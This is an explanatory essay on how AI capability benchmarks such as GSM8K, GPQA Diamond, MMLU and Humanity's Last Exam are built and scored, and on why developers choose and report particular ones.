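# How AI capability benchmarks are chosen, and why they keep changing

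## What a benchmark is and how a score comes to stand for a capability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that turns each model's results into a number, so that researchers can compare models. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label, software bugs to repair or games to play. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way to compare methods. Developers, the companies and organisations that train and release models, publish benchmark scores with their new models. Readers often take a high score as a sign that a model is more capable in general, but the score only measures how many tasks the model did correctly under particular conditions.

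### The four links, with GSM8K as the example

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. For each one, they looked for the ability of interest (which they call the "phenomenon"), the task that should draw on that ability, the metric that scores the answers, and the claim the creators make about the ability based on the scores. In their worked example, GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is the same as the reference answer.

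OpenAI created GSM8K to study a weakness in the language models of the time, which did well on many tasks but struggled with calculations of several steps (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). Contractors wrote about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one example, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total, 72. A single question or task in a benchmark is called an item.

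The contractors wrote out every step of their solutions, but the metric scores only the final answer. A model gets full credit if it reaches 72 by faulty reasoning and none if it reasons well but makes a mistake in the last sum.

Cobbe and colleagues also chose the task mainly for its difficulty rather than for the arithmetic. They wanted problems that were hard but not hopeless for the largest models of 2021, and they passed over a harder set, MATH, because models did too badly on it to show progress. The difficulty of a benchmark chosen this way is set by the models of its year. The best results in 2021 were so low that Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated, naively by their own account, that a model given ordinary training on their problems would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to solve 80% of the test. Their largest model had 175 billion. By mid-2024, reported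 scores for the top models were above 95%.

### Why one model gets several scores

A language model only produces text, so separate software has to give it the benchmark's questions and extract its answers. Researchers call this software, with its prompts and tools, the harness or scaffold. Even a simple harness, like the one for GSM8K, involves decisions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues showed each model five solved examples before every question and took the last number in the response as the answer. They also had to raise the limit on response length from 256 to 1,000 tokens (short chunks of text), because the default cut some models off mid-solution. Having room to write out the steps can greatly affect a model's score. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a small model to give the final answer directly,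 it solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out its working.

Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ. Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, got an average of 55% over 16 runs. It attributes the gap to different settings but cannot say which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts. Epoch AI also found that a few weak models scored 13% to 15% on the test, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing. These models had put their answers in the wrong format, so the scoring software gave them no credit.

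When the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools, the harness also controls what the model sees at each step, which tools it has and when it must stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, and among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. One of its examples comes from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another. In the first harness, the scores of six leading models spanned only 4.9 points.

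Much of that evidence comes from public leaderboards. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) note that nearly all such comparisons rest on one run per combination of model and harness, although scores from ten identical runs can differ by as much as 6 points. They tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. No harness led consistently. On their larger set of software tasks, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points, and on the hardest tasks, changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same setup. Some pairings still showed large differences. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

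Other results from late 2026 mostly agree with this. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, changing the harness moved average scores by less than a point, while the best and worst models were 27.2 points apart. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 0.3% of the variation in outcomes to the harness, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between model rankings from different harnesses ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement. A harness will rarely make a weak model look strong, but it can easily reorder models a few points apart. A lead of two or three points therefore means little unless both models ran more than once in the same harness.

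A score also needs something to compare it with, usually a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same items. Only 32.4% of the articles in the review by Bean and colleagues include one. GSM8K has no human baseline in the strict sense. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem, but they did not test any students. Zhang, Da and colleagues later had 14 people solve as many of the problems as they could in 15 minutes. They solved about four each, which shows how fast they worked but not how many they would get right with enough time.

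### From a score to general capability

A model that scores 95% on GSM8K has answered 95% of the benchmark's items correctly in one particular harness. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists three conditions for using that score to predict the model's success on new problems of the same kind. The model must not have trained on the test items, the items must be a random sample of such problems, and there must be enough of them. With 1,000 items and a score near 95%, the margin of sampling error is about 1.4 points in either direction.

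Saying that the model can reason mathematically in several steps is a different sort of claim. It depends on whether school word problems are a fair stand-in for such reasoning, and testing the model on more word problems would not help settle that. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence tests. They call the issue construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability it is said to measure.

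The broadest claim is that a model scoring 95% on GSM8K is more capable in general than one scoring 85%. This requires that models that are better at arithmetic also be better at law, programming, translation and other tasks. That may be true, but GSM8K has no questions on those subjects, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

Nobody can observe general capability directly, so researchers have to use proxies, as Bean and colleagues say of "intelligence". They often choose these proxies for practical reasons. Epoch AI started with GPQA Diamond and a set of competition mathematics problems because they were convenient to run, not yet too easy and already in frequent use. Raji and colleagues describe the best-known "general" benchmarks as samples of convenience, assembled from whatever data a team had at hand, and conclude that no such dataset can represent general ability. But Freiesleben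 and Zezulka think that scores can support broad conclusions if researchers spell out the extra assumptions and gather evidence for them. On both views, a score alone is not enough to support a broad claim about capability, though people have often treated it as if it were.

### From ImageNet to MMLU

Modern benchmarking began as a response to exaggerated claims. In the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US military, had spent years funding AI research that promised a great deal, and it had trouble telling whether anything had improved. It adopted what researchers call the Common Task Framework, in which competitors train their programs on the same public data and a referee scores them on data they have not seen. The tasks were narrow and practical, such as recognising speech.

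ImageNet brought this method to object recognition on a much larger scale. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, in which a program was right if the correct label was among its five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. It also gives a human error rate of 5.1%, which became the target for later programs. That figure came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised less and labelled fewer images, got 12.0% wrong.

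*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a program with an error rate of 4.94%, below the human figure, but warned that this "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". Machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects, and the program's advantage came partly from tasks such as telling apart the 120 or so dog breeds among the categories. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, and according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) the organisers then retired that part of the contest.

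Language research went through a similar cycle faster. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) averaged results from nine existing tests into a single score. The tests included judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. They wanted to reward models whose knowledge of language carried over from task to task, and they chose these tests because the field had "implicitly agreed" that they were challenging and interesting. A little over a year later, the best model scored 88.4, compared with 87.1 for people without special training.

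The team that made GLUE followed it with a harder benchmark, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They acknowledged that much of GLUE's original goal was still out of reach, since models did no better than chance on some features of language, but GLUE's score could no longer show further progress. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and asked other researchers for more. From about 30 proposals, they rejected, among others, tasks that a model of the time already did too well on and tasks that people could not do without long training. What went into a test of "general" language understanding therefore depended partly on what models in 2019 did badly. The team had no fair way to weight the eight tasks, so they counted each equally.

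SuperGLUE lasted about as long as GLUE had. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best models reached essentially human-level scores on it about a year after its release, and concludes that such tests were missing something. Models had by then been trained on a large part of the internet, but the tests did not measure what they had learned about subjects like medicine or law. The new benchmark, MMLU, has 14,079 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, which students gathered from free online sources, including practice papers for professional exams. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while guessing would give 25%. The human figures are 34.5% for online crowd workers and 89.8% for experts, though the expert figure is partly what the paper calls an educated guess. MMLU's creators expected it to be "an enduring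 and informative goalpost". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it with ImageNet and SuperGLUE among the tests on which the best models now match or exceed the human baseline.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer tell them apart. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe how this usually happens. Scores start below 50% and level off somewhere around 90% to 95%, then researchers attribute the remaining errors to faulty items and move on. This happened with GSM8K, and some developers stopped reporting it. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems were faulty, but Vendrow and colleagues discarded 26 of the 300 they sampled. That many faulty items is enough to change the ranking of models that score near the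 ceiling. When Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, compared results before and after such a clean-up, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second place. Yet some of the remaining mistakes were the models' own, and on most of the cleaned-up tests no model got everything right.

The other common trouble is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data. To test for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and kept them unpublished. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. The leading models scored little or no lower. They may also have seen the old problems, but they could solve new ones of the same kind.

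## How a few tests become the ones that everyone reports

Developers follow a convention when they choose which benchmarks to report with a new model, since no organisation decides this for them. The convention usually forms in stages. A research team publishes a benchmark, with scores for a few existing models. A prominent developer includes it in the press release or blog post announcing a new model. Rivals then report it too, so that readers can compare the models. Eventually reviewers and journalists expect it, and a developer that leaves it out may seem to be hiding something.

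### How an early choice sticks

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks and describes how a few tests become standard in academic research. Teams often introduce a benchmark together with a new model. If the model becomes popular, other researchers cite the benchmark too, even if its creators chose it for practical reasons and never expected it to become a standard. Reviewers then look for results on it, and researchers report them even when a more specialised test would suit their work better. This makes it hard for newer benchmarks to compete with one that is already widely cited.

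Some standards began almost by accident. Researchers in image processing long tested their programs on a photograph known as Lena, from the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*. According to the most credible account, a team needed a picture and someone happened to walk in with the magazine.

An established benchmark also affects what researchers work on. Eriksson and colleagues describe a path dependency in which dominant benchmarks reinforce the methods that do well on them and discourage others. They cite Koch and Peterson's work on how several approaches to machine learning, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks. Deep learning scores rise reliably with more data and computing power, so adding both became the safest way to get a publishable result. Deep learning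 also worked very well outside benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the benchmarks caused.

Most benchmarks never become standards. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, using results from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published scores. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined.

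Ott and colleagues then compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own public leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones, and 50% had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20%. Popular datasets also covered more kinds of task. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference.

Forty datasets are too few to show that a leaderboard makes a benchmark popular, and well-known teams, which would attract attention anyway, may be more likely to build one. Ott and colleagues also estimate that the website held only about a third of all record-setting results, so some benchmarks that look abandoned were probably in use. Neither a leaderboard nor a famous affiliation is evidence that a benchmark measures the right ability.

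### What developers highlighted in 2025

The data in that study end in 2021. Since then, developers' announcements have largely replaced academic papers as the place where people learn which model is best. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers: Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Baidu, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. According to the notes to their dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*, a benchmark counted as "highlighted" if the announcement named it and showed a score in a main table or figure.

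Of the 231 benchmarks highlighted in the announcements, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer each, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The study's breakdown implies that about 17 were used by six or more of the 11 developers. The convention of reporting the same tests therefore covers a small core of benchmarks, and each developer chooses the rest for itself.

Some of this variety arises because the study includes models that work with images, audio and video, and a developer has no reason to put a speech-recognition test in the announcement of a text model. Baack and colleagues do not separate this effect from developers choosing different tests of the same ability, so 63.2% probably overstates how much developers of similar models disagree about which tests to report.

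Some developers release many more models than others, so counting releases alone would give those developers too much influence over the ranking. Each benchmark's score is instead the square root of the product of the number of developers and the number of releases that highlighted it. Suppose two developers highlight benchmark A in a total of 32 releases, and eight developers highlight benchmark B in a total of 18. A scores √(2 × 32) = 8 and B scores √(8 × 18) = 12, so B ranks higher although it appeared in fewer releases.

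AIME 2025, that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination for high-school students, came first. GPQA Diamond was second, although its creators wanted hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise an AI whose answers they cannot easily check. The ranking also varies by type of developer and model. In the table, open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models are those whose developers keep the parameters private.

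| Benchmark | Content | Overall rank | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder version of MMLU | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | college-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
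| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 10 | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |

AIME 2025 ranks first overall, though it isn't the top benchmark for any group in the table. MMMU ranks sixth overall because Western developers use it heavily, but it ranks 30th among Chinese developers. The groups have fewer benchmarks in common than the overall ranking suggests.

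Use also falls off steeply. Even AIME 2025, the most popular benchmark, appears in fewer than half of the announcements (46.8%), while the tenth most popular appears in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. These percentages fit a total of 94 releases (44, 23 and 15 of them) but not 139, perhaps because the analysis counts different sizes of one model as a single release.

Two developers who report the same benchmark may have measured different things. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), an analysis of published AI test results, found that 95.6% of the records left out the limit on response length, the setting that had cut off some models' answers on GSM8K. It also found that 93.9% left out the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Few results came from more than one source, and when they did, the sources often disagreed.

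Of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, 71.9% had come out in the previous three years and 28.1% in 2025 itself. Baack and colleagues name SWE-bench Verified as by far the most widely adopted benchmark of 2025, followed by Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. However, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The comparison also leaves out AIME 2025, a mathematics contest written for teenagers, because no paper introduced it and so it has no publication date in the dataset. With both corrections, AIME 2025 was the new test that spread fastest in 2025, and Humanity's Last Exam leads among those that researchers built for AI.

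The new benchmarks also cover different abilities. All 12 that test multi-step planning date from 2025, as do 7 of the 13 that test tool use. Over the same year, developers highlighted tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often and tests of agents more often.

LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that highlighted it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has listed it under instructions, "post-training" and "text". Some of these labels look more like table headings than claims about an ability, so the true disagreement is probably smaller than the figure implies. But a reader comparing two announcements could easily think the same programming problems test two different abilities.

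**Who makes the benchmarks.** Of the people who created the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks from 2025 the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%, and among those that Western developers highlighted, industry's share reached 64.5%. Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and OpenAI highlighted 10 of its own. Baack and colleagues see a trend away from independent tests, but their evidence for it is indirect because they only have announcements from one year. The older benchmarks in their data are the ones still in use in 2025, which may not be typical of what developers used earlier. The percentages are also based on the number of people, so a benchmark with a large team counts for more.

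In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The report did not stop the exam's spread. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the announcements highlighting the exam came after the report. That share is less striking than it sounds, because the exam had appeared only in January, so developers were still adopting it, and July was just past the middle of the year studied.

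Part of the exam's appeal was publicity. The *New York Times* covered its release under the headline "When A.I. Passes This Test, Look Out". Baack and colleagues also cite Rasmus Kleis Nielsen's finding that industry sources tend to lead news coverage of AI and that journalists often accept their claims at face value. If so, the public hears about the benchmarks that developers choose to highlight. Researchers also start from developers' choices. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of saturation, draws its 60 benchmarks from developers' technical reports.

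Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now work less as standard measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices". Besides the labels, they point to five popular tests of general knowledge, at least one of which appeared in 74.5% of the announcements: GPQA Diamond, MMMU, MMLU-Pro, MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. The papers behind these tests distinguish knowledge from reasoning but never define the difference. The MMMU and MMLU-Pro papers present their tests as measures of progress towards "Expert AGI", a system that matches the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Baack and colleagues argue that a developer that highlights a rising score on such a test implies that its model is getting closer to replacing human workers.

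The study clearly shows that developers select and describe benchmarks to suit themselves. It is weaker evidence of whether they measure their models badly, because release announcements are advertising and nobody expects them to be complete. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the more technical documents in which developers usually report tests of bias and safety. They found that no announcement highlighted such a test, but developers may well have run these tests without advertising them.

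### Why a score is missing

Because models share so few benchmarks, any table that compares many models on many tests has gaps. Agarwal and Jain (2026) had this problem in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, which uses only published scores to compare Indian models with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. A gap may mean that the developer did not run the test, or ran it and did not publish the result. Agarwal and Jain list three reasons for leaving out a test besides not having run it: saturation, cost and positioning, which means presenting a model to its best advantage. The public record rarely shows which reason applies, but each would produce a different pattern of gaps.

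Saturation is a good explanation for why leading developers stopped reporting the oldest tests. None of the four leading developers reported a score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and they had also stopped reporting HumanEval and MBPP, which consist of short programming tasks. Sarvam-105B, the strongest Indian model on these tests, scored 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500. All these tests are cheap to run, and a leading model would very probably do well on them, so neither cost nor fear of a bad result is a likely reason for leaving them out. The 2025 rankings also fit this explanation. MMLU came 35th among closed models, which included many of the strongest, and 6th among open-weight models, where it could still show differences.

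It does not explain everything, though. LiveCodeBench was the most reported benchmark for open-weight models but only the 14th most reported for closed ones. A year later, the best score on it from the four leading developers was 82.6, so their models had probably not reached its ceiling in 2025. Developers of closed models preferred SWE-bench Verified, which is closer to a programmer's work and to the products these developers sell.

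Cost matters more for small developers than for large ones. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Few others could afford that. Cost may help explain why no Indian model in the comparison had a score on any of four tests of long software engineering tasks, though the models may also be weak at them. The OpenAI example suggests that the richest developers will pay for a result they expect to look good, so for them cost is hard to separate from positioning.

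Positioning is the explanation critics suspect most. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that developers usually test a new model on many specialised benchmarks, and nothing stops them from publishing the good results and withholding the rest. In an example from Agarwal and Jain, Claude Opus 5 had the best score of the four leading models on SWE-bench Pro, at 79.2%. GPT-5.6 led on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Vibe Code Bench, but Anthropic had published no scores on these three. Anthropic may have withheld weak results, or never run the tests. Either way, GPT-5.6 led partly because Claude Opus 5's scores were missing, and a reader comparing the models could wrongly conclude that Claude Opus 5 was good at only one kind of programming.

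*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests the suspicion that developers train for the benchmarks they report, or report only the flattering ones. It estimates each model's capability from 9 benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported, and again from 10 that none had. Either practice should make models look more capable on the first set. The comparison gave no statistically significant evidence of this.

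That result is evidence against large-scale manipulation, but it cannot rule out selective reporting by individual developers. A benchmark went into the "reported" group if at least one leading developer had published a score on it. If one developer published a score because its model won and a rival left the benchmark out because its model lost, the analysis would count that benchmark as reported for both. With only 19 benchmarks, the analysis could also miss a modest effect.

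How a company wants to position its model can also affect the scores it publishes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, cites cases in which companies tried several variants of a model on a benchmark, or compared a new model with rivals' outdated scores. These practices are easier to document than an omitted score because they leave a number that someone can check.

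If a leading developer doesn't report a score on a test from several years ago, the test is most likely saturated. Readers can infer very little from a missing score on a newer test, and only an independent run can supply the score.

### Choosing by argument

A developer that follows the convention reports a benchmark because others do. It could instead start with a question and look for a test whose result would help answer it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) proposes such questions about how AI will affect the world.

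Three of them are mainly economic:

- Can AI do whole jobs, rather than narrow tasks?
- Is it improving in areas where a breakthrough would have large effects, such as hacking, operating a computer or guiding a technician through a repair?
- Is the gap between the leading developers and the rest the same in every field?

The other six concern AI capabilities themselves:

- Why do scores on different benchmarks rise together?
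- Can AI do AI research?
- Can it learn a task through repeated attempts?
- How much does it gain from longer thinking?
- Do skills from training carry over to unfamiliar tasks?
- Can it come up with new ideas?

For the question about jobs, Epoch AI mentions three tests of increasing realism. In MirrorCode, a model rebuilds a large piece of software from scratch. The Remote Labor Index takes real projects from freelancing websites, and people compare the AI's work with a human freelancer's. Andon Café is a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. For the question about learning, Epoch AI built EBR-bench, in which a model plays the same long board game many times. If scores rise with practice, testing a model once before its release will underestimate what it can do later.

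Researchers who start from a question, rather than from popular benchmarks, can find gaps in what is being tested. Ott and colleagues describe a study in which they compared the tasks doctors most wanted AI to help with against existing medical benchmarks. For some of the most urgent tasks, such as documentation and administrative work, they found no benchmarks.

But choosing a question does not settle which test to use. Andon Café is perhaps the most direct evidence about whether AI can run a business, but one café does not produce a score that could rank ten models. Epoch AI itself expects such work to take the form of repeated case studies. Some of its questions also depend on the convention of reporting the same tests, because nobody can compare the leading developers with the rest unless many models take the same ones. The list of questions is also one organisation's judgement of what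 matters, although Epoch AI states its reasons, so others can dispute them.

Another approach is to calculate which benchmarks are worth running. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so many scores add little information. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) looked for a small set of benchmarks that predicts a model's scores on the rest. The largest dataset of published results in the study covered 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and two underlying dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

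The method has two parts. The first predicts missing scores. Smola rescales each benchmark so that its average is zero and its spread is one, and estimates the correlation between every pair from past models. If a new model has taken the selected benchmarks S, the prediction for the remaining ones U is

ẑ(U) = R(U,S) · R(S,S)⁻¹ · z(S)

Here z(S) holds the model's rescaled scores on the selected benchmarks, R(S,S) holds those benchmarks' correlations with each other, and R(U,S) holds their correlations with the remaining benchmarks. This is an ordinary linear regression, though in practice Smola adds a small correction to keep the calculation stable. He judges it by R², the share of the variation in the remaining scores that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

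The second part chooses S, the set of selected benchmarks. Smola recommends a rule called facility location, which takes each benchmark's highest correlation with any selected benchmark, counts negative correlations as zero, and adds up the results. The program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the benchmark that raises the total most.

Suppose there are four tests, two in chemistry, one in law and one in history. The chemistry tests correlate at 0.95 with each other, law and history correlate at 0.8, and each chemistry test correlates at 0.4 with law and with history. Selecting one chemistry test gives a total of 1 + 0.95 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.75, more than law or history would give. Adding the second chemistry test raises the total to only 2.8, while adding law instead raises it to 1 + 0.95 + 1 + 0.8 = 3.75, so the program picks law. The total is "submodular", which means that each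 addition helps less as the selection grows. Mathematicians have proved that for such totals, picking one item at a time reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

On MMLU, one well-chosen subject predicted scores on the other 56 with an R² of 0.860, compared with 0.751 for a random subject. With five subjects, the figures were 0.919 and 0.890. Careful choice helps most when only a few tests can be used. When Smola allowed for the subjects' different lengths, a selection with 1% of MMLU's questions still had an R² of 0.836.

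Smola compared facility location with six other ways of choosing benchmarks on 11 tables of scores. It did significantly better than random choice in half of the 32 comparisons and never significantly worse. A closely related method, which takes into account what the selected benchmarks predict together, was slightly better in a few cases. Facility location also held up on models released after the selection, though Smola had only one such test for each table and setting.

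An earlier version of the paper recommended a different rule, which favours benchmarks that share the most information with the rest. Smola withdrew that advice after finding that the rule had seemed to beat a rival because of how rounding errors broke a tie.

Smola names several limits. A selection only predicts results on the kinds of benchmark included in the calculation. When he left out a whole group, such as one type of language task, the selected tests predicted results on that group no better than randomly chosen tests did. Developers might also train their models for a short list once everyone used it, and nobody knows how quickly a selection goes out of date. The calculation can only choose from existing benchmarks, so if none of them tests what doctors need, the selection won't either.

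The most serious difficulty is how developers report scores. The calculation assumes that scores are missing at random, but Smola thinks this unlikely, because which benchmarks a model is tested on depends on its age, popularity and developer. One of his tables, BenchPress, compiles the scores of 83 models on 49 benchmarks from papers and model cards, and two thirds of it is empty. On BenchPress, no method did significantly better than choosing benchmarks at random. With five benchmarks, facility location reached an R² of 0.053 and random choice 0.120. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate how the benchmarks were related.

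## Exams as a measure of general capability

Four of the benchmarks that developers highlighted most in 2025 are exams: AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and MMMU. Each consists of questions with known answers, much like those that schools and professional bodies set for people.

Exams appeal to AI researchers for practical reasons. Many of the questions already exist, so a team can collect them instead of inventing tasks. A program can grade thousands of responses by comparing each letter or number with the answer key. People have also taken the same or similar exams, so readers can compare a model's results with theirs. Most readers have some idea of what it takes to pass a law exam, which makes a score on one easier to interpret than 70% on a new benchmark.

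Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, describes the classic recipe for reasoning benchmarks in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026). The tasks contain only text, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts can do the tasks within several hours and still outperform AI. Because the experts start ahead, a rising score shows models catching up with them. Burnham argues that this recipe no longer works, after several years in which researchers made each new exam harder than the last.

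### How researchers built the main exams

MMLU's questions came from free online sources, which made them cheap to collect. But a model might have read the same practice papers during training, and questions meant for students are limited in difficulty. By January 2025 the best models scored above 90%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Later teams asked experts to write new questions.

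David Rein and colleagues built GPQA in 2023 to help with a problem in AI safety. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which answers are good, and this stops working when a model knows more than its judges. The search for better methods is called scalable oversight. To test a method, researchers need questions that experts can answer but capable non-experts cannot, even with a search engine. The non-experts can then act as judges who know less than the AI, and the experts' answers show whether those judges reached the right conclusion.

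Rein and colleagues created GPQA by hiring people who had a PhD in biology, physics or chemistry, or were working towards one, to write multiple-choice questions. Two other experts in the same field tried each question, and the writer revised it after the first expert's comments. Three experts from other fields then tried it with free use of the web, spending more than half an hour per question on average. Experts in the field got 65% right and those from other fields 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions on which both experts in the field agreed with the writer and most of those from other fields failed.

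Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ranks GPT-6 Astra first on the GPQA Diamond set with 96.3%. Third place is one point behind, or two questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* compares these scores with the experts' 65%, but that figure comes from the larger GPQA collection. The Diamond set has no fair expert score of its own, because its questions were chosen based on how human checkers did on them. Models have clearly reached expert level on these questions, but their lead over experts is smaller than the 31-point gap suggests.

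Developers' own GPQA scores seem reliable. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models from 2023 to 2025, one per developer, with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference, so the 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not typical. But Epoch AI's results have a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could not detect a gain of a point or two from a developer choosing favourable settings.

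These scores provide little evidence about supervision, the subject Rein and colleagues wanted to study, because a model takes the test without a human judge. Baack and colleagues think high GPQA scores feed a narrative that superhuman AI has outpaced human oversight. To find out whether people can still supervise a high-scoring model, researchers would have to run the experiments that Rein and colleagues wrote the questions for.

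The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Phan and colleagues describe it as the last broad academic exam with fixed answers that anyone would need to give to AI. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes and the chance to become co-authors of the paper.

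Contributors had to submit questions with short answers that nobody could quickly find online. One published example is about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Software first gave each question to several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve them, and the organisers published 2,500 and kept others private.

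GPT-4o first scored 2.7% and o1 8.0%, partly because the organisers had used those models to filter out questions the models could answer. A later model of equal ability that made different mistakes would have scored higher, so some of the early rise in scores may come from the filter. The effect was probably modest, because DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the filtering, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions.

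Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The top score on 12 February 2026 was still slightly lower, at 48.4%, by Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In 2026, a year after the release, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors published a revised account in *Nature* under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The revision no longer describes the exam as final, and it mostly uses the abbreviation HLE instead of the full name.

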